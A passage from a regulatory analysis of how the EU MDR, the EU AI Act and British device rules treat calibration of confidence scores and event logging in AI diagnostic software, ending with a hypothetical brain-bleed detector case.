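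Suppose a manufacturer expects a miss rate of 6.4%, based on the Würzburg result of 20 missed bleeds out of 314. If the rate doubles, the manufacturer will need about 115 confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At Würzburg's prevalence, that means about 1,100 scans. A manufacturer with several hospital customers could collect these within weeks, but only if the hospitals report which bleeds the software missed.

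Miscalibration could fall under the same rule. The MDR counts as an incident both a deterioration in performance and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". A device that displays 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time arguably fits both descriptions. But the manufacturer will have little reason to look for such errors if its surveillance plan doesn't state how often predictions with each score should be correct.

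### What the AI Act adds

The table gives the main duties in the AI Act that bear on confidence scores and logs.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Calibration evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Manufacturer | Build in automatic event logs | Not mentioned |
| 13 | Manufacturer | Give hospitals the accuracy figures and the information they need to interpret the output | Permitted, and hard to do without if the product displays a percentage |
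| 14 | Manufacturer | Enable people to oversee the system and notice anomalies | Permitted |
| 15 | Manufacturer | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and declare the metrics | Permitted |
| 19 | Manufacturer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Not mentioned |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Not mentioned |
| 72 | Manufacturer | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Permitted |

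#### Does "accuracy" include calibration?

The case for calibration rests mainly on Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the accuracy rule as requiring manufacturers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify which metrics are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy either.

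A manufacturer could therefore declare sensitivity and specificity and argue that it has complied. That argument is good for a product that shows only a flag, but weaker for one that shows a percentage, because the percentage is also an output and a hospital can't judge from sensitivity whether to believe it. Article 13 requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that lets hospitals interpret the output and use it appropriately. For a displayed percentage, that arguably includes calibration evidence.

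Two other parts of the Act support this reading. The technical file must explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, and a manufacturer that displays probabilities would struggle to justify using AUROC alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a passage urging manufacturers to communicate performance without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties, so this passage is only supporting evidence. One notified body could ask for calibration evidence on these grounds, and another could accept the same product without it.

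#### What has to be in the log

Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the full logging rule. The system must record events relevant to identifying when it may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and to the hospital's monitoring of its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record, and suggests drift detection for monitoring.

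The same article has a more detailed list that applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It requires start and end times, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's own compliance page, wrongly presents these as general minimum requirements. A bleed detector could log all four and still omit its score and software version.

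Monitoring is a good reason to log the system's output for every scan. But Article 12 covers only events that the system records automatically, so a log could comply with it and still contain no diagnoses to compare with the confidence scores.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that manufacturers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. For breast-screening software, the appropriate period is much longer. Article 26 imposes a similar duty on hospitals. Manufacturers and hospitals must each keep only the logs they control, so a hospital may have none to keep if the software runs on the manufacturer's server.

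#### Oversight and monitoring

Article 14 is the only one of these provisions that mentions both anomalies and automation bias. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override that output. But awareness may not be enough, because even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong advice in experiments. The article doesn't require a manufacturer to show that its warnings change what clinicians do, so a company might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual.

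Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so its duty depends heavily on that manual. The hospital must take a monthly comparison of scores with diagnoses into account if the instructions describe one, but it has no clear duty under the article to check calibration if they don't mention it. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities, and stop using the system.

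Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime. Hospitals may provide some of this data, but the article doesn't oblige them to send every diagnosis, so the manufacturer and hospital still need a contract to link their records. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A template that required observed frequencies at each level of the confidence score would do more for calibration than any provision in the Act.

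### When the duties begin, and which products escape them

The July 2026 amendment delayed the rules for AI in medical devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which duplicated duties to relax |
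| 2 August 2028 | Articles 12 to 15, 19 and 26 begin to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Article 72 won't cover diagnostic devices until August 2028, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk doesn't apply until then. The amendment didn't explicitly postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

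A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals could still be buying bleed detectors without Article 12 logs well after that date. Products intended for public hospitals may have to comply by the 2030 deadline, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

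The exemption could also discourage improvements. Adding a constant to the log-odds probably wouldn't count as a significant change in design, but retraining the network might. A manufacturer that knew its older model was drifting would then have to weigh the benefit of a better model against the cost of complying with the AI Act.

The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where device law gives at least equal protection, but it can't limit Articles 26 and 72. The MDR contains no general duty to log events automatically, so relaxing Article 12 for a bleed detector would be hard to justify.

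Manufacturers and hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the amendment made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital could use staff training to explain what the percentage on the screen means.

### The dispute over moving devices out of the AI Act

The AI Act lists product laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices, but apply to products in Section B only through the product's own law. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

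Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move devices to Section B. But the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe regrets that it prevailed in the final negotiations.

A separate proposal from December 2025 would still make the move as part of a wider revision of the device regulations. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's commentary from mid-2026, expects that revision to become the main forum for the dispute. The revision was still a proposal in mid-2026, so manufacturers can't rely on it when planning for 2028.

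Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices moved to Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it. MedTech Europe replies that the move would reduce duplication without reducing oversight, because device law already covers the same risks. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that, under the proposal, specific AI Act requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act.

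The industry's argument is reasonable for clinical validity, which the MDR already covers thoroughly, but much weaker for logs. If the move went ahead and the Commission didn't adopt an equivalent rule, European law would no longer require the automatic records that monitoring depends on. Calibration would be less affected, because neither law explicitly requires evidence of it.

### Joint guidance and draft standards

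On 19 June 2025 the European Commission announced *MDCG 2025-6*, joint guidance from the EU's expert groups on medical devices and AI. It explains how the AI Act applies alongside EU medical device law. According to OpenRegulatory, manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical file and surveillance plan, as long as they fully meet both sets of requirements. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but notified bodies tend to follow it.

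Harmonised standards could have more influence, because a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and a companion part on accuracy and robustness. The companion part could settle whether a product that outputs probabilities needs a calibration test.

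Neither draft creates that presumption yet. The July amendment gives late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and the product laws together. Until those standards exist, a manufacturer has to persuade its notified body that its chosen metrics and log fields are adequate.

### Surveillance and reform in Britain

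Great Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic AI as software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains. Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations.

The 2002 rules sometimes leave it unclear whether software needs an outside check. The answer depends largely on whether the software performs "direct diagnosis". MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists uncertainty about the classification of AI devices among its main findings. A company might argue that a bleed detector only reorders a radiologist's list and so belongs in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify most products themselves.

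Britain's surveillance rules are newer and stricter. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow a detailed surveillance plan, report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, and report significant upward trends in other incidents. iatroX, a clinical AI company, says the change tightens the duty to monitor real-world performance, including that of software. A company that displays confidence percentages will find it hard to monitor performance properly without a calibration check or an automatic log for each case, though the rules require neither.

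#### What the AI Airlock found

In its AI Airlock programme, the MHRA works with companies on real products to find where existing rules fit badly. The pilot, which ended in April 2025, covered four products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* includes case studies of a language model that could invent information or give different answers to the same question, and of the trade-off between explaining a result and getting it right.

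Another pilot product, FAMOS from Newton's Tree, monitors AI devices made by other companies. MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) describes the aim of FAMOS as detecting safety problems and changes in performance in real time. Such monitoring is relevant to hospitals that buy closed products.

The next phase covered generative AI, planned changes to models, and AI for laboratory diagnosis. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled tests don't reproduce real-world performance well enough, so manufacturers should design monitoring from the start. For example, MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report* notes that laboratories prepare and scan tissue slides differently, which can affect the software's performance.

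These findings support the case for local calibration checks but don't make them mandatory. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the pilot's workshop reports are not formal guidance. The programme will inform the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA on future rules. A third phase focuses on surveillance after sale and oversight across a device's lifetime.

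In 2024 the MHRA announced that it planned to move much diagnostic AI into higher risk classes, so outside assessors would review more of it. This would close part of the classification gap, but assessors would still need a reason to ask for calibration evidence. Neither the plan nor the commission's advice has legal force until the government changes the regulations.

### A test case: good ranking, no calibration report

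Suppose a company sells a brain-bleed detector with an AUROC of 0.95. In a test at several hospitals, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. The company has never checked its calibration. Its only log is a debug file containing processing times, memory use and error codes. The regulatory result depends partly on whether the screen shows a flag or a percentage.

| Rule | "Suspected bleed" | "Bleed, 62%" |
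|---|---|---|
| MDR: accuracy before sale | Probably passes | Falls in a gap |
| MDR: surveillance after sale | Fails if the debug log is the only source of data | Fails for the same reason |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Probably passes | Arguably fails Article 13, with Article 15 unclear |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Great Britain: before sale | Passes, possibly without an outside check | Falls in a gap |
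| Great Britain: surveillance after sale | Fails if the debug log is the only source of data | Fails for the same reason |

AUROC alone wouldn't be enough to pass review before sale, because it doesn't show how many bleeds the product misses at the threshold it uses. Sensitivity and specificity measure the flag's accuracy at that threshold, but they aren't evidence that the percentage is right.

The debug log is inadequate under Article 12 because it records nothing about the software's answers. If the program clears a scan with a large bleed, the log shows only that processing took two minutes. Surveys, studies and complaints from hospitals might still provide enough evidence for the surveillance rules in the EU and Great Britain, but they wouldn't fill this gap in the log.

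The date of the first sale could matter more than any of this. If the company puts the product on the EU market in July 2028, neither AI Act requirement in the table will apply until it significantly changes the design, but if it waits until September, it will have to fix the log first.

The company could probably satisfy Article 12 fairly easily by recording the software version, threshold, input checks, raw score and displayed result for every scan. The calibration gap is harder to close by law, because the company could remove the percentage, test it properly, or persuade a notified body that sensitivity and specificity are enough.
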